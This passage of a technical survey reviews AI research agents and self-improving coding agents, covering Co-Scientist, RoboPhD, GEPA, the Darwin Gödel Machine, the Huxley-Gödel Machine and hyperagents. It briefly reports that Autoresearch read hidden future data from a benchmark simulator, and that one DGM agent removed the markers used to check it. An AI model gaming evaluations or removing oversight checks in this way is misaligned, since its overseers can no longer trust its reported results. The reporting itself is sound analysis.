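Co-Scientist proposed treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, by targeting proteins that control which genes are active. Experts selected three top-ranked targets, and Co-Scientist named drugs that act on them. Two of the drugs reduced fibrosis in small lab-grown models of human liver tissue without poisoning the cells. One was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that one outside researcher, Steven O'Reilly, saw nothing new in the result because the drugs' effect on fibrosis was already well established.

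The best-known test was about how genes spread between bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, can build their own protein shells, but to infect a new cell they need tails from phages, the viruses that attack bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found in experiments how identical cf-PICIs could turn up in different bacterial species, but hadn't published the answer. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that cf-PICIs can use tails from many different phages, which lets them enter more species.

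The dispute is over how much of this had already been published. Gottweis and colleagues say the system received only minimal background. But a 2023 paper from Penadés's group had "steals bacteriophage tails" in its title, and *New Scientist* reported that the researchers had supplied this paper to Co-Scientist. At the time, the group thought cf-PICIs took tails only from phages in the same cell, so the missing step was that they could also pick up tails elsewhere. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published, though in different places.

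Putting those pieces together was still useful, since specialists had taken years to reach the same conclusion, but it is a smaller achievement than discovering the mechanism with no clue about tails. The test also covered only one problem, which the researchers picked because they knew the answer, so we can't infer from it how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

People did much of the selecting in these studies. For the drug combinations, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours choosing what to test, and the other studies took similar amounts of time. The laboratory results therefore measure Co-Scientist and its expert users together, and don't test whether the hypotheses with the highest Elo ratings are the right ones to choose.

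### Judged ideas and executed ideas

Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang tested directly whether research ideas that look good still look good after someone carries them out. In an earlier study, researchers in natural language processing had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each received an idea at random, from either a person or the model, spent over 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a short paper on the results. Other researchers then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

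Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. The study covers one field and a model from 2024, so newer models may do better. But even the human experts who reviewed the original ideas overrated the model's, and a language model that judges from the text alone has the same problem.

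In one odd result of such judging, untested hypotheses from HypoAgents, another hypothesis-generating system, were rated slightly above abstracts of finished research. Duan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization*, took 100 research questions from highly rated papers at a machine learning conference. After 12 rounds of revision, the average Elo rating of the system's hypotheses had risen by 116.3 points and was 17.8 points above that of the real papers' abstracts. Under the Elo formula, a 17.8-point lead means that a hypothesis would win about 53% of its matches against an abstract.

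### Later tournaments

*EvoSci* (Xiong, Ren and Xiong, 2026) applies crossover one step earlier than Co-Scientist. It exchanges scientific concepts between clusters and uses the new clusters to suggest research problems. A language model's reviews determine which clusters survive. The paper compares EvoSci with other systems in a five-round tournament, where the judge is told that a top conference accepted one of two ideas and rejected the other. No conference had decided on either, so this tournament too measures how good the ideas seem from their written descriptions.

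*EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a team mainly at Huawei, follows the tournament with an experiment. One agent generates ideas and ranks them by Elo for novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. The winner becomes a full research proposal, and a second agent writes and runs the code to test it. A proposal fails if the agent can't produce working code within its budget, or if a language model concludes from the results that the method did worse than the baseline. A third agent records failed directions, along with promising ones from the top three ideas, in a memory that the system consults when it starts a new project.

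This gives later ideas some basis in experimental results, though only the winner of each tournament is tested. The memory also records the top three directions as promising based on their ratings, before any test. Lyu and colleagues report that EvoScientist beat seven other systems in both automatic and human evaluations of its ideas, and that its code ran successfully more often as the memory grew. A conference track for AI-written research accepted all six papers EvoScientist produced.

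Google has since connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated chemical reactor, as Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, and the reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to MXenes.

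## RoboPhD: an Elo competition between versions of an agent

*RoboPhD* evolves whole agents and rates them with the same Elo formula as Co-Scientist, but it decides matches using known answers instead of a language model's opinion. Borthwick and Ash (2026) built it to improve an agent that translates plain English questions into SQL, a database query language. A later version works on any agent whose answers a program can score.

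### One round

A round of the later version runs as follows:

1. The program draws 20 tasks at random from a training set, and three agents attempt all of them.
2. Each pair of agents counts as a match. The agent with the higher score wins, and equal scores are a draw.
3. The program updates the Elo ratings with K = 32. New agents start at 1500.
4. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, reads the agents' code, their scores and the logs of their attempts, and writes a new agent. It can refine one agent, combine several or try something new.
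5. The new agent attempts the tasks from an earlier round. Claude Code sees where it did better or worse than the agents in that round and can revise it before it competes. The developers call this step Deep Focus.
6. Under Borthwick and Ash's rule, the next three competitors are the last winner, the new agent, and one picked at random from the two other agents with the highest ratings.

Suppose three agents, all rated 1500, solve 13, 12 and 12 of 20 tasks. The first agent beats the other two, which draw with each other, so the ratings become about 1531, 1484 and 1485. If the first agent had solved all 20 tasks, the ratings would be the same, because the size of a win doesn't affect Elo ratings.

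### Rating agents that never met

Raw accuracies from different rounds are hard to compare. Borthwick and Ash found that accuracy commonly varied between 60% and 80% depending on the databases used in a round, so an agent that scored 75% in round 4 may be worse than one that scored 68% in round 12. All three agents in a round face the same tasks, and their Elo ratings carry over between rounds, so shared opponents provide a way to compare agents that never met.

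A new agent can also move up quickly, because it gains more points for beating agents rated above it.

One round of 20 tasks is weak evidence, though. RoboPhD's developers calculated that among three agents with true accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68%, the best would come first or tie for first in 45% of rounds. They compare this with a chance level of 33%, but ties are so common that three equally good agents would each come first or tie for first about 41% of the time.

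After 30 such rounds, the best agent had the highest Elo rating in 47% of simulations. Adding up each agent's correct answers over the same 600 tasks would have identified the best agent about 56% of the time. Elo does worse because it ignores the size of each win and gives recent matches more weight, but it still works when the agents have faced different tasks.

### Does Elo handle cycles?

Borthwick and Ash claim that Elo "naturally accommodates rock-paper-scissors dynamics". Elo can still rate agents that beat each other in a cycle, but the ratings can't show who beats whom, because agents in an evenly balanced cycle end up with roughly equal ratings.

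This matters less for RoboPhD than for football or StarCraft, because its agents don't interact. An agent's answer to a question is the same whoever else is competing, so cycles come from the choice of tasks. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of database, and the agents have these accuracies:

| Agent | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 80% | 60% |
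| C | 60% | 70% | 80% |

If each round used only one kind of database, A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each two times out of three. But all three agents average 70%, and RoboPhD is meant to improve average accuracy, so equal ratings are a reasonable result here.

A more serious problem is that Elo doesn't account for the size of a win. An agent that usually wins by one question but occasionally fails completely can have a higher rating than a more accurate agent. Some early SQL agents scored 0% on large databases because their description of the database was too long for the model to read.

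### Diagnostic output for the next generation

RoboPhD records anything an agent prints while it works, as well as its score, because the score alone isn't enough to work out why the agent made mistakes. The starting agents contain a few print statements as a demonstration, and Claude Code can add more to the agents it writes. For example, an agent that solves a puzzle by writing code can print whether the code ran, which examples the code failed and which answer the agent finally chose. Claude Code reads this output when it writes the next agent.

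The best agent for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, had 37 print statements, which recorded its model calls, the results of its generated code and its voting decisions. The developers didn't test RoboPhD without this output, so its effect is unknown, but evidence from a different system suggests that it helps. *optany unified text optimization can outperform specialized systems* (2026) found in three domains that detailed diagnostic feedback led to faster progress and much higher final scores than scores alone.

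### Spending nothing on validation

Many search methods reserve a fixed group of tasks, called a validation set, only for ranking candidates. The model that writes the changes gets the average score on these tasks but no details, so it can't tailor an agent to them. This makes the ranking more trustworthy, but it also means these evaluations give the model very little information about how to improve the next agent.

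Validation uses a large share of the evaluations when they are limited. With 1,500 evaluations, GEPA can try only about seven candidates if it uses 200 validation tasks, or about 13 if it uses 100. RoboPhD has no validation set and completes about 21 rounds, and nearly every evaluation both helps rank agents and produces logs for Claude Code to read.

RoboPhD risks overfitting because it uses the same pool of tasks to write the agents and to choose between them. It reduces this risk by drawing a new sample of tasks each round, so an agent first competes on tasks chosen after Claude Code wrote it. This helps less when the pool is small and the same tasks keep returning. The SQL version drew 150 questions per round from about 6,600, so it had little opportunity to memorise them.

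*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) shows what overfitting can look like. The study used GEPA to improve an agent's prompt on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase and 195 after the second. Much of the added text listed lessons about individual tasks and appeared to contain details copied from them.

RoboPhD has no validation set, and Elo ratings only compare agents with each other, so it also needs a separate test to measure its final agent's accuracy.

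The SQL agent did improve on such a test. Over 18 rounds it grew from about 70 lines to about 1,500. On the development set of BIRD, a standard SQL benchmark, its accuracy with Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 57.2% to 66.1%. The development set's 11 databases are separate from the 69 used in training. Stronger models gained less, with Sonnet 4.5 rising from 65.7% to 69.2% and Opus 4.5 from 69.0% to 71.3%. On the official test set, the Opus version rose from 72.16% to 73.67%, which placed it 16th on the leaderboard in December 2025. Almost all of that gain came from harder questions.

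### Two other ways to select

RoboPhD's developers compared it with GEPA and Autoresearch, which use different methods to decide what to build on.

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) picks a parent, runs it on a few training tasks, and has a language model read the results and write a child. If the child does better than its parent on those tasks, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

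GEPA then chooses the next parent by Pareto selection, which compares candidates on each validation task instead of only on their average score. Suppose candidate P solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, Q solves only task 4, and R solves tasks 1 and 2. P has the best average, but GEPA also keeps Q because no other candidate solves task 4. It stops using R as a parent because P does at least as well on every task. GEPA then picks randomly between P and Q in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best, so P has a 75% chance and Q has a 25% chance. A later child may combine P's general ability with whatever Q does differently.

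Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is simpler. A coding agent makes a change, tests it, and keeps it only if the score improves, a method called hill-climbing. The agent works in one continuous session, so it remembers what it has already tried. But hill-climbing can get stuck when every small change lowers the score and only a different design would raise it. A version that scores well by luck is also a problem, because later versions have to beat its score.

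### Four benchmarks, 1,500 evaluations each

In the comparison, each method started with the same agent for each benchmark and had 1,500 evaluations to improve it. The benchmarks were:

- **ARC-AGI:** the agent sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.
- **Text2SQL:** the agent answers questions about databases from BIRD.
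- **DocFinQA:** the agent answers numerical questions about company filings that average 123,000 words.
- **Can't Be Late:** a program decides when to rent cheap cloud computers that may be taken away at any time and when to pay for reliable ones, so that a job finishes before its deadline.

These are the scores on held-out test sets:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | RoboPhD | Autoresearch | GEPA |
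|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (accuracy) | 27.8% | 65.8% | 54.2% | 58.5% |
| Text2SQL (accuracy) | 52.2% | 64.5% | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| DocFinQA (accuracy) | 17.7% | 50.4% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| Can't Be Late (cost, lower is better) | $96.50 | $90.70 | $87.60 | $89.30 |

RoboPhD came first on three benchmarks and last on the fourth, Can't Be Late. The developers suggest that this benchmark rewards small adjustments more than new designs. Autoresearch's winning program for it has only 87 lines and doesn't use a language model. During development, Autoresearch had found a way to read future computer availability from inside the simulator, and the developers removed that access.

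On ARC-AGI, RoboPhD turned a 22-line agent into one with 1,013 lines. The first agent asked the model for all of a puzzle's answers in a single call. The final agent has the model write code for each puzzle, checks the code against the examples and tries again if it fails. It also asks for direct predictions as a fallback. Rounds 18 to 20 added a voting system. In round 21, Claude Code concluded that voting was spoiling good answers and went back to a simpler version. Part of the improvement comes from calling the model more often, since the rules allowed up to ten calls per puzzle.

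The comparison gives a single score for each method on each benchmark, with no spread across repeated runs. RoboPhD's lead over the next method was 7.3 points on ARC-AGI, 3.8 on Text2SQL and 2.2 on DocFinQA, and the two smaller leads could easily change in another run.

It's also unclear how much of the lead came from Elo selection. RoboPhD and Autoresearch both used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to write agents, while GEPA called the same model directly. The limit of 1,500 evaluations didn't count the work of writing new agents. Without Deep Focus, RoboPhD's DocFinQA score fell to 41.2%, well below Autoresearch, but RoboPhD still led on ARC-AGI and Text2SQL. KotH, a RoboPhD variant, did better than the standard version on ARC-AGI and Can't Be Late but worse on DocFinQA and Text2SQL.

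The case against validation sets is also incomplete. Cutting the validation set from 200 tasks to 100 improved the scores of both GEPA and Autoresearch on all four benchmarks, by 1.0 to 9.1 points on the three that measure accuracy. The developers take this as a sign that the best size under a tight budget is close to zero, but they didn't report results with 20 or 50 tasks. Sets of that size might have kept some protection against overfitting while using much less of the budget.

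### The lack of an independent comparison

RoboPhD's developers ran this comparison and adapted Autoresearch for it. No outside group seems to have repeated it yet. GEPA's developers report that their system raised an ARC-AGI agent's accuracy from 32% to 89%, but they used a stronger model and allowed four times the spending per puzzle, so this doesn't show which method is better.

Independent work supports the claim that evaluation uses most of GEPA's budget. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) compared GEPA with another evolutionary method on seven prompt-writing tasks, with ten runs for each. Validation and the small checks before it used 85 to 98% of GEPA's tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. GEPA's median token use was 2.2 to 3.4 times the other method's, even when GEPA could stop early. The study did not include RoboPhD, so it provides no evidence about Elo.

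GEPA has also changed since the comparison. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) modified it to test several changes in parallel, which made it about three to four times faster on two benchmarks. Most of the parallel versions matched or beat the original on held-out tests.

### Replacing the score with a judge

RoboPhD needs a correct answer for every training task. For many jobs, such answers are expensive or don't exist, but a language model may still be able to pick the better of two attempts. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng et al., 2026) used such comparisons to search for better answers to a task. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) used them to evolve agents.

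A judge decides whether a new version of an agent joins the population. The new version and its parent both attempt three training tasks, and for each task the judge picks the better of the two outputs. The new version joins if it wins at least as many comparisons as its parent. The judge is a language model with no extra training, and in the main experiments it is the same model that runs the agent.

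Liu and colleagues tested two main versions:

- **Adaptive Focus** uses the judge to accept or reject children but still chooses parents by their scores on 12 to 30 validation tasks. Every ten rounds, a language model decides whether the judge should look at the final answer alone, at the answer and its reasoning, or at overall quality.
- **Soft Elo** also replaces the validation scores. Each child competes with its parent and three random members of the population on three tasks, which gives 12 verdicts. The verdicts update Elo ratings that start at 1600, and agents with higher ratings are more likely to become parents. Rating changes are smaller when the agent was less confident in its previous answer.

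The main experiment evolved prompts with GEPA for five model configurations on four tasks: answering questions that need several documents (HotpotQA), checking claims (HoVer), following precise instructions (IFBench), and removing personal information from text (PUPA). Adaptive Focus matched or beat ordinary GEPA in 17 of the 20 combinations, and its average score was 3.2 points higher. Soft Elo did so in 13 and averaged only 0.6 points higher.

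The paper's headline result is that the best of six judge-based versions matched or beat the single ordinary version of GEPA in all 20 combinations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if all seven were equally good, GEPA would be expected to come first in only about three. The test sets were also small, with 30 or 50 tasks. Three runs of Soft Elo on HotpotQA with the same settings scored 57.6%, 68.4% and 61.2%, a wider range than RoboPhD's lead on any benchmark.

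"Reward-free" is also too strong a description of the experiments. For every method, Liu and colleagues reported the test score of the version that did best on the validation set, so even Soft Elo used known answers to pick its final agent. The appendix also places the judge after GEPA's usual score check, and a child had to pass both, so the judge would be an extra filter rather than a replacement for the score.

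The experiments on evolving code suggest that a judge works best alongside a score. On a problem of packing circles into a square, adding the judge while still using the full score to select parents improved the result from 1.92 to 2.25. The judge alone reached 1.94. On a task of scheduling database transactions, the judge alone did 7% worse than the full score, and 14% worse when the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5. Having the judge compare two programs usually worked better than having it score each one separately, which supports the choice of pairwise judgements.

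Soft Elo's worst result was on HotpotQA with the small model Qwen3-8B, where it reached 59.3% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for ordinary GEPA. Accuracy was similar with different judges, at 59.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60.3% with Gemma-4, so the problem there was probably the loss of validation scores for choosing parents rather than a weak judge.

On PUPA, by contrast, the choice of judge seemed to matter. With Gemma-4 judging Qwen3-8B's outputs, none of the judge-based versions beat ordinary GEPA, which Liu and colleagues attribute to unreliable verdicts. But the best version was only two points behind on a 30-task test, so chance could also explain the result. The judge also requires extra model calls. Adaptive Focus made about 1.7 times as many calls as ordinary GEPA, and Soft Elo about 2.4 times as many, so the method makes most sense when labelled examples cost more than the extra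 calls.

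## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that rewrite their own code

In RoboPhD, Claude Code writes every new agent but never changes itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) instead evolves coding agents by having each parent edit a copy of its own code to produce a child. An agent that gets better at programming should therefore also get better at improving itself, so the gains might build on each other.

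### Proof and experiment

The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. Part of its program searches for a proof that a rewrite of its own code would increase its expected success, and the machine makes the rewrite only once it has the proof. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search. *Goedel Machines* argues that such rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits of what a formal system can prove.

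Such proofs are out of reach for real agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which seems useful but may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on the model's training and the task. The DGM therefore makes the change first and then measures the result on a benchmark. Unlike a proof, a measurement can be wrong, but the DGM keeps an archive of earlier agents, so a bad change doesn't end the search.

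### One iteration

The first agent consists of a language model with fixed weights and some Python code around it. It has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. An iteration then works as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, together with the failed repair and the test results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue, the usual format for requesting a feature in a software project.
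3. The parent receives the issue as an ordinary coding task and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. The program adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

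On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children could still edit code. The program discarded the others.

In step 2, o1 also sees the benchmark's hidden tests, which the agents never see while solving a task, so the feature it proposes could leak answers into a child's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no hard-coded answers. In a separate experiment, however, one agent removed the markers used to check it, as a later section describes.

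### Choosing a parent

The selection rule favours agents that score well and have few children. For an agent with score α and n children that can still edit code, the program calculates

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

w = s × h

An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its w divided by the sum of w over all agents in the archive. Agents with perfect scores are ineligible.

Suppose that the archive holds three agents:

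| Agent | Score α | Working children n | s | h | w | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 26% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 70% |
| C | 20% | 2 | 0.047 | 0.333 | 0.016 | 4% |

B is the most likely parent even though A solved more tasks. B's weight halves to 0.134 after one working child and falls to 0.090 after two, slightly below A's. C always has some chance of being selected, so the search can return to a weak agent much later.

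Children that can't edit code don't count towards n, so an agent that produces only broken children keeps its full bonus, and the program may go on choosing it.

### Results after 80 iterations

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from Python projects, which people screened to remove unsolvable ones. Polyglot has smaller exercises in six programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the self-editing and worked on the SWE-bench tasks, while the cheaper o3-mini worked on the Polyglot tasks.

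The Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

The search also used the 200 SWE-bench tasks to compare agents, so the winner's score is probably a little too high. Luck can't explain most of a 30-point gain, though, because the standard error of a 50% score on 200 tasks is only about 3.5 points. The effect of selection is easier to see on Polyglot, where the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

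Many of the changes gave the agent better tools. One child could view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file. Other children made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, or used information from earlier attempts in the next one.

One of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent was to have the agent check each repair before submitting it. If the repair is empty or alters only test files, the agent resets the project and tries again, up to a total of three attempts. The new prompt includes a description of what went wrong and an instruction to change the main source code. This helps the agent solve some tasks on which it would otherwise have submitted nothing useful, though it doesn't make the model better at finding bugs.

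### Removing the archive or the self-improvement

To find out which parts of the DGM mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three altered versions. In the first, the starting agent wrote every child, so the modifier never improved. The second had no archive, and the latest working agent was always the next parent. The third kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
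|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

With a fixed modifier, scores still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full DGM. Self-improvement therefore accounts for at most 11 points of the gain on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. Most of the rest comes from ordinary evolutionary search with a capable model writing the mutations.

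The version without an archive did so badly partly because it had to build on its latest agent, even when that agent was poor. A fairer comparison is with a version that always builds on the best-scoring agent. Allowing weaker parents as well raised the DGM's score 8 to 10 points above that version's. Two of the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents.

Three DGM runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is unlikely to be chance. The paper reports no repeat runs for SWE-bench, where each run was far more expensive. The versions with a fixed modifier or no archive ran for the same number of iterations as the DGM on SWE-bench, but they cost about $10,000 each, less than half as much.

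### Transfer to other models and tasks

If the evolved code only suited one model or benchmark, its gains would disappear elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tried the best agents with other models and on other tasks:

| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
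| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot itself. In another test, an agent that evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

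The Polyglot agent transferred much less well. Its gains with other models were just over one point, though Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence of generality. Changing the model also raised the score as much as the whole search did. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the unevolved starting agent scored 32.0%, slightly more than the evolved agent scored with o3-mini.

The model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and keeping children stayed fixed throughout. The agents also couldn't alter the benchmark or o1's diagnosis step. In principle, an agent that writes Python could rewrite the training program for its own model, but the experiments didn't include this because training is expensive.

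### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The DGM relies on the assumption that a good coding agent will produce good descendants. But an agent may score well because of a trick that leaves little to build on, while a weaker agent may have a flexible design that later changes can exploit. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) proposed judging each agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. The method (HGM) is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word clade in this sense.

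The HGM adds up the tasks passed and failed by an agent and all its descendants, and uses the combined success rate as an estimate of the agent's potential. Suppose that two agents each have two children:

| Agent | Own result | Children's results | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 24 and 21 of 60 | 75 of 180 (42%) |
| B | 24 of 60 | 33 and 30 of 60 | 87 of 180 (48%) |

The DGM's rule would choose A almost twice as often as B, because A's own score is higher and both have the same number of children. The HGM favours B because B's children scored higher than B did.

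The HGM uses Thompson sampling rather than simply taking the highest pooled rate, which may rest on only a few tests. It draws a random success rate for each agent and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws come from a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate is given the results so far. For a lineage with S passes and F failures, the parameters are τ(1 + S) and τ(1 + F). A lineage with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and can still be picked.

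The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. At the start τ is 1, and B would get the higher draw about 90% of the time. When half the budget is gone, τ is 2 and the curves are narrower, which raises that figure to about 96%, so the search explores early and concentrates on the strongest lineages later.

The HGM also tests agents one task at a time, whereas the DGM gives each working child a fixed batch of tasks even if it fails the early ones. The HGM uses a second round of Thompson sampling, based on each agent's own results, to decide which agent to test next. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This rule allows about 55 agents after 800 tests, whereas giving every agent 60 tests would cover only 13.

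Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to the true potential of every lineage could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs uses none of the budget, and that each self-modification uses one unit of it. The HGM only estimates that potential, so the theorem doesn't show that the HGM itself is optimal.

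### How well lineage predicts success

To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues compared it with the best score that each agent's descendants reached. They left the branch containing the best descendant out of the estimate, which would otherwise have included the score it was being compared with. They made the same comparison for the DGM and for SICA, another self-improving coding agent. In SICA, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, the best agent so far makes the next change.

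On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation with descendants' success was 0.78 for the HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM when estimates based on more tests were given more weight. Without that weighting, the HGM's lead was much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM. On Polyglot, the HGM led clearly with or without weighting. An agent's own score predicts its descendants' success to some extent, but not very well.

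The three methods then started from the same agent, with 800 tests each. For SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the changes and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. Two Qwen models did the same jobs for Polyglot.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
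| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The HGM's lead over the DGM is about two tasks on each benchmark, which is too small to establish that the HGM finds better agents. Its time savings are much larger, but they come partly from running tests and self-modifications in parallel, so they don't show how much the lineage score contributes.

In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, the HGM raised a GPT-5 mini agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested this agent on SWE-bench Lite, another selection from the same collection. On the 207 Lite problems that weren't in Verified, it scored 40.1%, solving 11 more tasks than its ancestor (34.8%) and one more than SWE-agent (39.6%), a leading human-designed agent using the same model. With GPT-5, the evolved agent scored 48.8%, again one task ahead of the best entry on the leaderboard. These results support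 the paper's claim to have matched human designs, but they don't show that the agent surpassed them.

One weakness of pooling is that a distant descendant's result counts as much as a child's, even though the ancestor may have contributed little to it. *Beyond the Node* (2026) adapts the lineage score to a search for problem-solving rules and gives distant descendants less weight for this reason. Both the DGM and the HGM make each child from one parent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), covered in the next section, removes this restriction.

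### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024. On 23 February 2026, it published an audit concluding that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. The auditors examined 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that reject correct repairs. They also found that some of the benchmark's problems were in leading models' training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

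At least 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. This makes absolute scores hard to interpret, and a lead of one or two tasks even harder. Comparing a starting agent with its descendant is more reliable because both use the same model and are evaluated on the same tests. The DGM's rise from 20% to 50% is too large for faulty tests to explain.

Faulty tests can also misdirect the search. In the DGM, o1 proposes changes after reading about a failed task. If the test was wrong, o1 is looking for a fault in a correct repair. This becomes more common as agents improve. An agent that solves 20% of the 500 problems fails 400, and the 82 problems with known faulty tests make up at most about a fifth of those failures. An agent that solves 61.4% fails 193, and the share could be over two fifths.

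Memorised problems raise the scores of both the starting agent and its descendants, but better tools may help the descendants use solutions that the model partly remembers. They would then improve more on SWE-bench than on new bugs, so the DGM's transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot is better evidence of general improvement than the SWE-bench score alone.

Wang and colleagues also tested their best agent on SWE-Bench-Live, which uses more recent problems. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, it scored 27.0% on the Lite version, ahead of the previous best of 24.7%. They don't report a score for the starting agent with that model, so it isn't clear how much evolution contributed to the result.

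### Hyperagents

The DGM's method depends on the task being programming. An agent that gets better at judging research papers won't necessarily get better at editing code. People also wrote the instructions for o1 with coding agents in mind. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems by letting the agents change the part of the system that proposes changes.

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent performs the task being evaluated, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent can read the whole archive and past results, and it chooses what to change. Initially, the task agent makes only one call to a language model, and the meta agent has only a shell and a file editor. The archive works as in the DGM, with a similar rule for choosing parents.

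Over 80 iterations, hyperagents raised their median score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%. The original DGM had gone from 14.2% to 30.7%, so hyperagents did about as well without instructions designed for coding.

Zhang and colleagues then ran 100 iterations on two other tasks together. In one, the agent predicts whether a machine learning conference accepted or rejected a paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training, for a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are median test scores over five runs:

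| Method | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The increase from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the gain, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. Part of the improvement was learning to reply with "accept" or "reject" as expected. The human-made reviewer is a better baseline, and its score of 0.630 is within the hyperagents' 95% confidence interval of 0.590 to 0.750.

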